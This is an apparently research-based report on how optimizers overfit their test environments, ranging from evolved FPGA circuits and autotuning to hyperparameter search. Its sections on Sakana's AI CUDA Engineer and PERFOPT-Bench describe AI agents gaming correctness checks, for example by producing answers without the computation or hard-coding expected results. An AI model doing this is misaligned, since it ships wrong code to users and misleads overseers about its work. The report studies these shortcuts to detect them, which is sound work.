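Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were set to 1, the search first overfitted to the measuring instrument. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, which gave these useless circuits a small positive score, and the population got stuck on them.

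After that correction, the circuits improved slowly but steadily. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 650 the output had begun to differ between the tones, and by generation 3,500 it looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 five-second tests.

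### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which parts of the final circuit contributed to its behavior, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. About half of the cells and wires had no such path. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at a constant value and scored the circuit again, keeping the change if the score did not fall. Fixing any one of certain cells in one corner reduced performance too little for a single test to detect, but fixing all of them reduced it noticeably. Thompson checked those cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

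Thirty-two cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of them had no path to the output, but the circuit still performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. Fixing one cell whose output was unused severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers follow rules that keep both effects from disturbing the logic, but the search had no such rules.

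Bird and Layzell write in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing mechanism relied on a subtle analog property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that changed internal delays according to the input frequency.

### Other temperatures, another corner, other chips

During the run, the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output flickered for one of the tones. The circuit's only time reference was the delays in its own components, which vary with temperature.

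The circuit coped far better with new inputs than with changes in temperature. The search had used only two frequencies, but the output was steady at one level for all frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at the other for all those below 1.6 kHz. A held-out test with new tones would have shown excellent transfer without revealing the temperature problem.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations in the new region restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, the best circuit again got worse and a different one worked perfectly. The loss was modest and easy to repair, partly because the algorithm kept 50 variants, whereas a loop that keeps only its best candidate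 has no others to try.

The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type, and a more recent experiment found much larger losses. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) revived this kind of work on an inexpensive modern FPGA. They first loaded a simple hand-built oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, which gives an idea of how much such chips ordinarily differ. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency.

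Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the evolved oscillator's frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. It was not very stable even under normal conditions, when its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues tested only one evolved circuit this way, so the contrast with the handmade oscillator is suggestive but doesn't establish how fragile evolved circuits usually are.

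### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson had expected circuits to fit the conditions of the search too closely. In the 1997 paper, he proposed to remedy this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

Thompson later built a smaller apparatus, called the Evolvatron. He continued the search from the first experiment's final population, using five chips near the limits of a specified range of conditions. These conditions were temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness emerged in four of the five cases.

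Thompson and Paul Layzell later evolved a robust tone discriminator from scratch. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, describe a keep-or-discard loop that made three random changes to a single circuit in each round. Four chips tested each candidate at once, and the score was

$$F = \min_{c=1,\dots,4} E_c,$$

where $E_c$ is the score on chip $c$, less a penalty if the output kept switching during a constant tone.

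Taking the minimum is stricter than taking the average. Suppose an incumbent scores 0.90 on every chip, and a change raises this to 0.95 on three of them but lowers it to 0.85 on the fourth. A loop that used the average would keep the change, because the average rises to 0.925, but this loop discards it because the minimum falls to 0.85. From the same starting scores, a trick that works on only one chip can't raise the minimum.

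Silva and Floriano report that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes of temperature. But it solved an easier problem than its predecessor, because this time the chip received a 6 MHz clock signal. The search was free to use or ignore the signal, and the final circuit used it. A digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behavior exactly, whereas no simulation had ever reproduced that of the 1997 circuit. The gain in robustness therefore came with three extra chips and the loss of what had made the first circuit remarkable, its ability to tell the tones apart without a clock. Bird and Layzell describe a similar general trade-off, in which constraints on the search make circuits easier to understand but remove whatever advantages an unconventional design might have.

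Testing circuits on several chips still covers only a sample of possible conditions. Thompson warned in 1997 that no search could test every combination, and the same limit applies to any method that scores candidates in varied environments.

### The oscillator that became a radio

Layzell had also tried to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady wave, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to work with. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. With $a$ for the output's amplitude, $f$ for its average frequency over 20 samples, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest of those samples, the score was

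$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

if $f$ was above 60 Hz, and just $a$ otherwise. The fraction is largest when the frequency holds steady, and the bracket when it hits the target.

Layzell wanted the 60 Hz cutoff to stop circuits from scoring by picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, but it did not exclude other signals in the laboratory. Some high-scoring circuits turned out to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of oscillating stably. The 20 samples took only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

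A radio needs an antenna and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the antenna, and an open switch provided the input. Layzell had not meant the search to use either one. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

Half of the 20 runs did produce real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency, but replacing the transistors in a typical circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because they were using it as a path to ground. One of these circuits worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a plain resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

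Other oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once Layzell reloaded a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, and it failed only if he set the switches in a different order from the original. The circuit seems to have depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only from one loading sequence. Disconnecting the iron presumably disturbed that condition by sending a jolt through the mains. Without the further tests, the report would have wrongly said that the circuits needed the iron.

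### A fault in a simulator

Optimizers also exploit flaws in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, a program searched for ways to brake an aircraft as it lands on a carrier, and the score penalized large forces on the aircraft. The program found that an enormous force overflowed the simulator's number format and was recorded as zero, so a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft received a perfect score.

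Thompson's circuit could tell the tones apart on its own chip, but the braking solution worked nowhere, because the simulated landing was not a real one. Both gains came from a feature of the test environment that the designer had left out of the task description. Cases of AI-written code include both kinds of result, and the kind that works nowhere tends to show larger measured gains.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

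In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes and speeds up GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the first comprehensive agent framework for fully automatic kernel discovery and optimization. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. The system then tried to make the kernels faster, saved the optimized versions and combined ideas from them in a final stage. Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own.

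Outside users started to read the published kernels, and within days of the release Clark (2025) reported in the newsletter *Import AI 401* that one of them had found kernels that got around the correctness check. A flaw in the harness let a kernel pass without doing the whole computation, and skipping work can make a kernel very fast.

Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* describes a postmortem in which Sakana admitted that its system had found ways to bypass checks, including those for accuracy. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the company's statement, in which Sakana added that the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". Sakana apologized, said it had made the harness more robust and promised to revise the paper and the results.

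This was both reward hacking and a clear failure of transfer. The faulty kernels' speed depended on a quirk of one harness, and in a real program they would give wrong results. Not all of the kernels were faulty, and Clark still called some of the results impressive. But the headline figures mixed real improvements with false ones, and readers could separate them only by examining the code.

Later in 2025 Sakana's researchers released robust-kbench, a benchmark meant to be harder to exploit. They criticized existing kernel benchmarks for having loopholes and too little variety in test conditions. The new benchmark uses language models to screen candidate kernels for errors before they run on the GPU, and it tests kernels in varied scenarios. Closing a loophole stops kernels that skip the work, but it doesn't catch a correct kernel that is fast only at the tested sizes. Varied test conditions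 can expose both kinds.

### Shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench

Cui and colleagues checked their own results for the kind of faults that outsiders found in Sakana's kernels after publication. For PERFOPT-Bench, they ran seven combinations of language model and agent software, once each, on 12 tasks. Each task was a working C program with deliberate inefficiencies, and hidden tests checked that the faster version was still correct. After the first round, a few speedups were far too large to explain as ordinary optimization. An automated screen flagged suspicious cases, and a performance expert read the agents' logs and code.

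The audit found seven shortcuts. Cui and colleagues discarded those results and, in six of the seven cases, obtained a valid result under a stricter task description.

| Model and agent software | Task | Shortcut | Speedup in the valid rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Text processing | Produced the answers without the work | 11.9× |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Text processing | The same, and altered the output | 10.3× |
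| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Build performance | Bypassed what the code was meant to do | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Build performance | Bypassed what the code was meant to do | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sparse solver | Produced the answers without the work | 13.1× |
| Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode | Sparse solver | Produced the answers without the work | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | Climate model | Substituted a file made by the build | None |

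The climate-model shortcut had shown a speedup of 110 times, and another of the seven had shown 493 times. The largest speedup that passed the audit on any task was about 23 times.

Agents built on two different models independently found the same shortcut on the sparse solver, a program for large systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero. The table also shows two agents taking the same kind of shortcut on three of the four affected tasks. Both findings suggest that the shortcuts came from weaknesses in the tasks rather than quirks of one model, although models trained on similar text may also have learned similar tricks.

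In the reruns of the solver, GPT-5.5 made the program 13 times as fast by legitimate means, while Kimi's valid version was very slightly slower than the original. The shortcut had hidden this difference in the first round, when both agents appeared to have achieved a large speedup.

Cui and colleagues' stricter description suggests how the shortcuts worked. It forbids programs to hard-code expected results, workload sizes or random seeds. A dictionary lookup must return a value that the program stored, not one derived from the key. That rule makes sense only if the benchmark's values followed some pattern. A program that relied on the pattern would pass every test drawn from the same data but fail when a user stored values that didn't follow it. The description also warns agents that the final evaluation may replace the benchmark and run randomized tests.

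An audit that starts from extreme results can miss shortcuts with moderate effects, since one that made a program 12 times as fast would look much like the legitimate speedups on these tasks. Cui and colleagues say that their audit was not exhaustive, and that a single reviewer judged the suspicious cases, some of which were open to interpretation. They also measured every speedup on one Windows computer with an Intel processor, and their hidden tests checked only whether programs still gave correct answers, so the programs might not be equally fast on another machine.

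### Why the cases do not give a rate

A single good case report can establish that a mechanism exists. The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped, and when Thompson fixed the value of an unconnected cell, the output degraded. An agent's log is weaker evidence because the reader has to judge whether a change fits the task or only the test.

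None of the reports establishes how often overfitting happens. Thompson's circuit came from one run. Bird and Layzell give the number of successful oscillators but not the number of radios. Seven shortcuts in the 84 first-round runs of PERFOPT-Bench would come to about 8%, but the reviewer looked mainly at suspicious results, and Cui and colleagues decline to treat their observations as a measured rate. They saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5 and none in the logs they read from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. With so few logs, that difference may be weak evidence about the models, and a more capable agent may search harder near the limits of the task.

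The published stories are also a selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that many researchers in the field have such stories, which used to circulate only among practitioners, and its contributors sent in the ones worth telling. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell compared the radio to a child's original solution to a common problem: "It always makes you smile." People repeat stories like that, but nobody collects the runs in which the circuit simply worked.

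Smaller cases of overfitting can also go unreported. Users examined Sakana's kernels closely because the company had claimed a hundredfold speedup. A kernel that runs 8% faster on the test machine but 3% slower on the next GPU model doesn't attract that attention, and its owner will discover the slowdown only by timing the old and new versions on the new GPU.

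## Compiler studies of how speed depends on machine, input and memory layout

Engineers who speed up a program by hand follow much the same loop as an optimization agent. In *Measurement and Timing*, an MIT lecture, Devadas (2022) teaches this loop and warns that small improvements are hard to accumulate without reliable measurements. Compiler researchers have studied how reliable such measurements are and found that the speed of ordinary programs also depends on incidental details of the test environment. Their studies cover many programs, inputs and machines, so they give a better idea of the usual size of these effects than case reports do.

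### How the environment affects a program's speed

A processor does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch data from main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data and instructions in small, fast caches. A cache consists of short lines, typically 64 bytes each, and an item's address determines which lines can hold it. If a loop alternates between two arrays that map to the same lines, loading data from one may repeatedly evict data from the other. Moving one array to a slightly different address could remove the conflict and make the same code run faster. Speed can also depend on the alignment of instructions, which is their position relative to the boundaries between cache lines. On some processors, a short loop runs faster if it fits within one line than if it straddles two.

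Processors also predict which way each branch in a program will go, and start work on that path before the branch is resolved. A wrong prediction wastes that work. The processor bases its predictions on a table of past branch outcomes, and a branch's address determines which entry it uses. Two branches whose addresses map to the same entry can make each other's predictions less accurate.

The clock frequency can change which of two programs is faster. Suppose program A spends 60 milliseconds on arithmetic and 40 waiting for memory, while program B recomputes some values instead of fetching them and spends 75 and 20. B is faster, taking 95 milliseconds to A's 100. If the chip gets hot and its clock slows by a third, arithmetic takes 1.5 times as long but main memory is no slower. A is then faster, taking 130 milliseconds to B's 132.5. Moving to another processor generation can also change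 which program is faster, because cache sizes, prediction rules and memory speed all differ.

### Link order and environment variables

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, tested how much memory addresses alone can affect the apparent benefit of an optimization. Compilers offer numbered optimization levels, and they asked whether programs run faster at level O3 than at O2. They varied two details that have no effect on what a program computes:

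- **Link order.** Programmers usually compile a large program in pieces, which a linker then joins into one file. The order of the pieces determines where each function sits in memory.
- **Environment size.** Unix systems store settings such as the user's name and home folder in environment variables, and load them into memory before the stack, the area for a program's local variables. A longer user name can therefore shift the stack.

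They used the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, an earlier version of the standard benchmark set, on two Intel processors. For each program they tried 33 link orders: the default, alphabetical order and 31 random ones. They also increased the total size of the environment variables in 63-byte steps by lengthening one that the program never used. They ran each build five times in each setup, on nearly idle machines.

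The compiler's O3 optimization level seemed to slow the Perl interpreter by 7% with one link order and speed it up by 8% with another. For a program called lbm, changing only the total size of the environment variables moved the result from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup.

| Varied detail | Processor | Programs that O3 helped in some setups and hurt in others | Median range of the measured speedup |
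|---|---|---|---|
| Link order | Core 2 | 5 of 12 | 2 points |
| Link order | Pentium 4 | 9 of 9 | 8 points |
| Environment size | Core 2 | 4 of 12 | 1 point |
| Environment size | Pentium 4 | 6 of 9 | 4 points |

The typical effect on the newer Core 2 was small, but many of the gains that engineers look for are also small. Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed 88 conference papers with experimental results and found a median reported speedup of 10%. None of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

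Repeating a measurement does not expose the problem. The five runs in each setup agreed closely because they all used the same layout. A loop that kept the Perl build with the lucky link order would measure the gain again every time it reran the build. In this respect, a lucky layout resembles environment-specific overfitting rather than timing noise.

To check the cause, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address regardless of environment size. The benefit of O3 then stopped varying for every program except the Perl interpreter, which copies the environment into its heap, the memory it requests as it runs. Changes in environment size therefore still shifted the interpreter's heap data, and fixing the start of the heap removed most of the remaining variation. The researchers also saw signs in the processor's counters that some stack addresses caused many more delays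 when the program read data soon after writing it. They could not confirm this because the chip had no way to trace the delays to particular places in the program.

The best link order for the Perl interpreter on the Pentium 4 was not the best on the Core 2, so a vendor who tuned the link order on one processor could not rely on it for the other. Even averaged over all 12 programs, the speedup varied by 7% across 66 layouts.

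To correct for this, they deliberately varied the setup, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and ran the Perl interpreter three times in each of the 484 resulting setups. On average, O3 made the interpreter 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points. A single setup could have shown a gain or loss ten times as large.

These processors are now old, but *DeTRAP*, a 2024 paper on a security technique for RISC-V processors, reports the same pattern. Its timings varied by less than 0.1% from run to run, while changes in memory layout shifted them by 1% or more. *DeTRAP* therefore built each program in 100 layouts, both with and without the protection, and compared the fastest build of each version, so that both had the same number of chances at a fast layout. An optimization loop that tests a hundred candidates against one fixed baseline gives only the candidates repeated chances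 at a fast layout.

### Stabilizer

Comparing an optimized program with the original is difficult because the optimization also changes the program's memory layout, which can affect speed. Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, note that adding a single local variable can shift every other function and data item. They also found that changing the link order alone could reduce performance by as much as 57%. Their tool, Stabilizer, separates the effect of the optimization from the effect of the layout by repeatedly changing the layout while the program runs.

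At the start of a run, Stabilizer puts a trap instruction at the beginning of every function. The first call to a function triggers the trap, and Stabilizer copies the function to a random address and sends later calls there. It resets the traps every half second, so each function moves again the next time it is called. It also inserts random gaps of up to 4,096 bytes in the stack and allocates heap memory from a shuffled list of blocks.

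A 30-second run passes through about 60 layouts, so the effects of fast and slow layouts largely cancel. If a program's speed varies across layouts with a standard deviation of 2%, its average over 60 layouts has a standard deviation of only about $2/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.26\%$. Such averages tend to follow a bell curve, so standard statistical tests apply. The typical program ran 6.7% slower under Stabilizer, but this slowdown applies to both versions in a comparison.

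Curtsinger and Berger used the tool to test the LLVM compiler's optimization levels on 18 SPEC programs. Compared with O1, level O2 made a statistically significant change to the speed of 17 programs, three of which became slower. Compared with O2, level O3 significantly changed the speed of nine programs, three of which became slower.

They then tested whether each optimization level helped across the whole set. The p-value for O3 over O2 was 0.264, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if O3 had no overall effect. They concluded that the benefit of O3 was indistinguishable from noise. The p-value for O2 over O1 was 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but they describe the impact of O2 as significant in their abstract.

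The optimization levels clearly affected individual programs. Curtsinger and Berger found 26 significant differences in 36 separate tests at the 5% threshold, compared with the roughly two false alarms expected if neither level had any effect. The evidence was too weak to show that O3 helps programs in general, partly because it sped up some and slowed others.

A harness for an optimization agent could also time each candidate in several random memory layouts and compare the averages. This would take more runs, but the loop would be less likely to keep a version that was fast only because of its layout. It would not catch a candidate that is fast only on the test inputs or the test chip. Curtsinger and Berger ran all their tests on a single processor model.

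Users sometimes benefit from a lucky memory layout. Link order is fixed in the finished program, so a gain from it may reach everyone who runs that exact file on the same kind of processor. But the next edit to the program may undo that gain, and a gain that depends on the size of the environment variables can vanish when another user runs the program.

### Autotuning and iterative compilation

Some engineers seek machine-specific gains on purpose through autotuning, which automatically searches for a program's fastest settings on a given machine. According to *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026), most autotuners work in a loop, using each measurement to choose the next candidate. When the settings are compiler options, researchers call this iterative compilation or iterative optimization.

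A common setting is the tile size in matrix multiplication. The program cuts large matrices into blocks, called tiles, and works on one tile at a time so that its data stay in fast memory. If the tiles are too small, the program fetches the same numbers repeatedly, and if they are too large, they no longer fit in fast memory. The best size depends on the chip. In *Portable to Efficient* (2026), the best combination of settings was two to seven times as fast as the median combination on the GPUs tested.

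Hochgraf and Pai (2025), in *A Few Fit Most*, describe an autotuner as a function that picks one version of a kernel from a fixed set $K$, given an input $i$, a device $d$ and other conditions $e$, such as the operating system. With $T$ for running time, it looks for

$$k^{\star} = \arg\min_{k \in K} T(k;\, i, d, e).$$

The formula includes no other input or device. Hochgraf and Pai write that autotuning "overfits" and that engineers must repeat it whenever the device or the inputs change. In this report, the result counts as specialization if the program will run under the conditions of the search, and as overfitting otherwise.

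### Whether settings tuned on one input suit others

Most early studies of iterative compilation ran a program repeatedly on the same input and assumed that the best compiler options they found would suit other inputs. Fursin, Cavazos and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption with 20 data sets for each program in the MiBench benchmark suite. Most programs performed consistently across data sets, but the variation could grow considerably with many optimizations.

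In 2010, compiler researchers repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 1,000 data sets for each of 32 programs. For every program, at least one combination of compiler options reached 86% or more of the best possible speedup across all the data sets with Intel's compiler, and 83% or more with GCC. These combinations differed from program to program. They made programs up to 1.71 times as fast as Intel's highest standard optimization level did, and up to 2.23 times as fast as GCC's did.

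This is good evidence against the idea that tuning must overfit to its inputs. If an input's own best options would make a program 1.5 times as fast, 86% of that is still about 1.29 times. But the result shows that a good combination exists, and the researchers could identify it because they had measured all the data sets. An engineer who tunes on one input might find a different combination that does well only on that input. *Practical Iterative Optimization for the Data Center* (Fang, Xu and colleagues), a later paper by some of the same researchers, still lists among the obstacles to practical use that the best combination depends on the data set.

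The speed of GPU kernels can depend much more on the input. Hochgraf and Pai examined CLBlast, a library of mathematical kernels whose default matrix multiplication was tuned for two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024. For some other matrix shapes, that kernel reached less than 15% of the best known speed on one phone GPU. The difference probably arises because a tile size has to fit the shape of the matrices, while most compiler options affect how the code handles any input.

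### Moving tuned settings between GPUs

Sharma, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Goldmines*, measured what happens when tuned settings move to another chip. They wrote kernels for WebGPU, a standard that lets a web page run programs on any maker's GPU, and tested four GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. Their main matrix-multiplication kernel had 1,737 valid settings, and they timed all of them on every GPU, with matrix sizes taken from two small language models. They could therefore compare a transferred setting with the true best on the new chip. If $P_{d'}(k)$ is the speed of setting $k$ on device $d'$, and $k_d$ is the best setting on device $d$, the share of performance that survives the move is

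$$R(d \to d') = \frac{P_{d'}(k_d)}{P_{d'}(k_{d'})}.$$

| Kernel and change of environment | Average share kept |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, to another GPU | 77% |
| – with 4,096 rows | 89% |
| – with 64 rows | 68% |
| – with 32 rows | 72% |
| Matrix multiplication, same GPU, another browser setup | 70% |
| Attention, to another GPU | 89% |
| Matrix times vector, to another GPU | 95% |

In the worst case, a setting tuned on the Apple chip kept only 40% of the best speed on the Nvidia chip. Matrix-vector multiplication was much less sensitive, probably because memory speed limits it on every chip, so the exact settings matter less. Sharma and colleagues also switched Chrome's bounds checking (a safeguard against programs reading outside their own memory) on or off, and tuned settings lost 26 to 30% of the best speed from this change alone. An engineer who lists only the GPU model therefore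 leaves out an important part of the test environment.

Settings tuned for one machine can lose even more speed on another. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) swapped the best settings for an attention kernel between an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250. Performance fell by at least 20%, and in the worst case a setting tuned for the AMD chip reached only 7% of the best speed on the Nvidia chip. Some settings did not run on the other chip at all.

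*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found much smaller differences when it compared one fixed setting with the best of 72 on three types of GPU. The fixed setting took 1.4% longer at the median and 21.9% longer at worst, even though the fastest setting was the same on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Using one setting everywhere therefore doesn't always cause a large slowdown, even when the fastest setting differs between GPUs, because other settings may be almost as fast. Having only 72 settings to choose from may also have limited the gains from tuning.

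### Tuning for several environments

Sharma and colleagues also looked for compromise settings. For each matrix size, they picked the setting with the best average share across the four GPUs, which raised the overall average from 77% to 90%. Picking the setting with the best minimum share gave an average of 88%, but raised the worst case from 40% to 70%. The robust tone discriminator was likewise scored by its worst result on four chips. Sharma and colleagues scored the compromise settings on the same GPUs they used to choose them, so the figures do not show how well a compromise would do on a fifth GPU.

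Hochgraf and Pai ran a held-out test. They selected a small set of kernel versions using a public database of tuning results from 71 GPUs, then measured those versions on five of their own GPUs with many matrix shapes. They scored each combination of GPU and shape by the fastest version in the set.

| Versions in the set | Tuned on the 71 GPUs in the database | Tuned on the five test GPUs |
|---|---|---|
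| 5 | 1.57 times the best known running time | 1.23 times |
| 15 | 1.33 times | 1.09 times |

Variety in the search made a large difference. With 15 versions chosen from the results of only five database GPUs, about 20% of the test combinations came within 1.25 times the best known running time. Using the results of all 71 GPUs raised the share to 64%. Tuning on the actual test machines still gave better results.

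### From autotuners to AI agents

An AI agent that edits code faces the same caches, memory layouts and chips as an autotuner, and can just as easily select a candidate because of a lucky layout. Scoring candidates in several environments should help for the same reasons. The percentages may not carry over to agents, because an agent can write new code instead of choosing from a fixed set of options as an autotuner does.

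Choosing from a fixed list of settings limits how far an autotuner can overfit to its inputs, because however long it runs, it ends with a setting from the list. In Gallego's proof, the number of programs that need accurate scores is therefore the length of the list. For 1,737 settings, the bound is about the same as for an agent that has received ten yes-or-no replies. The number of programs an agent could end with, however, multiplies with every reply.

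The versions on a menu are also meant to compute the same thing and differ mainly in speed. Even this needs checking, as Hochgraf and Pai had to discard some CLBlast versions that gave wrong results. An agent has far more freedom. It can write code that no choice of tile size could produce, such as the fingerprinting code Gallego's models wrote for the Fourier transform.

A program can have good reason to branch on its input. Hochgraf and Pai note that Nvidia's cuBLAS library contains 24 matrix-multiplication kernels and can choose among them while a program runs. Such a library is meant to cover the whole range of inputs users may have. Timing a program on sizes between and beyond the tested ones distinguishes such a library from fingerprinting code.

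The loss is also harder to measure for an agent's code. Sharma and colleagues could time every setting on each GPU, so they knew the best result those settings could give. Nobody can list every program that an agent might have written, so the practical comparison is with the original program, timed alongside the agent's version on each new machine. Researchers did this in 2026 when they replayed benchmark patches on four cloud machines.

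## Records of machine-learning searches and competitions

Machine-learning engineers search for the most accurate model much as an autotuner searches for the fastest program on one machine. Their most common source of error is the limited set of examples on which they score each candidate. Researchers have published full records of many such searches, with scores on the data that guided the search and on data it never used, so it is possible to count how often a search overfits.

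### How a search overfits its validation data

AutoML systems choose a type of model and its hyperparameters, the settings an engineer would otherwise pick before training, such as the number of decision trees or a neural network's learning rate. A typical search divides its data into training, validation and test sets. It trains a model on the training set with each combination of settings, measures the model's error on the validation set, and keeps the combination with the lowest error. The search doesn't use the test set, which shows how well the chosen model does on new data. Many searches use cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each example is used for validation in turn, and averages the errors.

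Training fits the model to the training set, and the search then fits the hyperparameters to the validation set. The search picks the setting with the lowest validation error, but that error may be lowest partly by luck. Andrew Ng warned of this in 1997, and Cawley and Talbot examined it in detail in *On Overfitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They traced the problem to the variance of validation scores, which is large when data are scarce. In their experiments with synthetic data, validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, who set out to measure how common the problem is in practice in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), considered Cawley and Talbot's evidence from real data more limited.

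### Overtuning

Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" for a specific kind of loss: the search held a better setting earlier and replaced it with a worse one. Write $\lambda_t^{\star}$ for the incumbent after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ for the error of setting $\lambda$ on new data. Overtuning at trial $t$ is then

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^{\star}) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^{\star}).$$

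Suppose a search of 300 trials has four incumbents:

| Trial | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| 14 | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| 60 | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| 230 | 17.0% | 18.6% |

The last step lowered the validation error and raised the test error, so the search overtuned by 0.6 points. To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues divide this amount by the largest improvement any incumbent made over the first setting. That improvement was 3.0 points here, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value of 1 means the search lost all of its improvement.

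The final validation error in the example is also 1.6 points too low, but if the gap were the same for every setting, the search would still choose the right one. Only errors in the estimates that change how the settings rank can lead to a worse choice.

Schneider and colleagues applied these measures to seven published collections of search records, covering many datasets and model types. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. About 10% ended on a setting that did worse on new data than the first one tried.

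These percentages exclude about 38.5% of the searches, in which no incumbent beat the first setting by more than 0.001 on the test data, because the ratio becomes unstable when the improvement is that small. Tuning had almost nothing to offer in those searches but could still have done damage, so the percentages describe only searches in which tuning found a larger improvement that could then be lost. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

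For a closer analysis, Schneider and colleagues took 14,400 searches from one collection. Each search tried 500 random settings on a task with two possible answers. Their statistical model gives the effect of each condition on the odds of overtuning:

| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 0.62 |
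| CatBoost, a flexible tree-based method, instead of a simple linear one | 5.0 |

In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning rise with the length of the search until about trial 380 and then level off. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* likewise warns that overtuning may become visible only after a search has tried many settings, so a short test search may give false reassurance about a long one.

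Random search doesn't use past scores to pick the next setting, so the overtuning in these 14,400 searches came from picking the luckiest candidate, without the feedback that makes the theoretical worst cases so bad. Other searches in the same collection used feedback through Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and tries the settings that look most promising. These searches overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the amount of overtuning, when it occurred, was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model may smooth out some of the noise. A language-model agent that reads a list of past scores has no built-in smoothing of this kind.

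### Kaggle and ImageNet

People have also tuned models against shared test sets for years, and they seem to have overfit less than theory might suggest. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, a public leaderboard scores each entry on one part of the hidden data during the competition. Another part, used only once, determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

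For most of a decade, researchers judged new image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in largely the same order, and one model's lead over another was usually somewhat larger on the new images than on the old.

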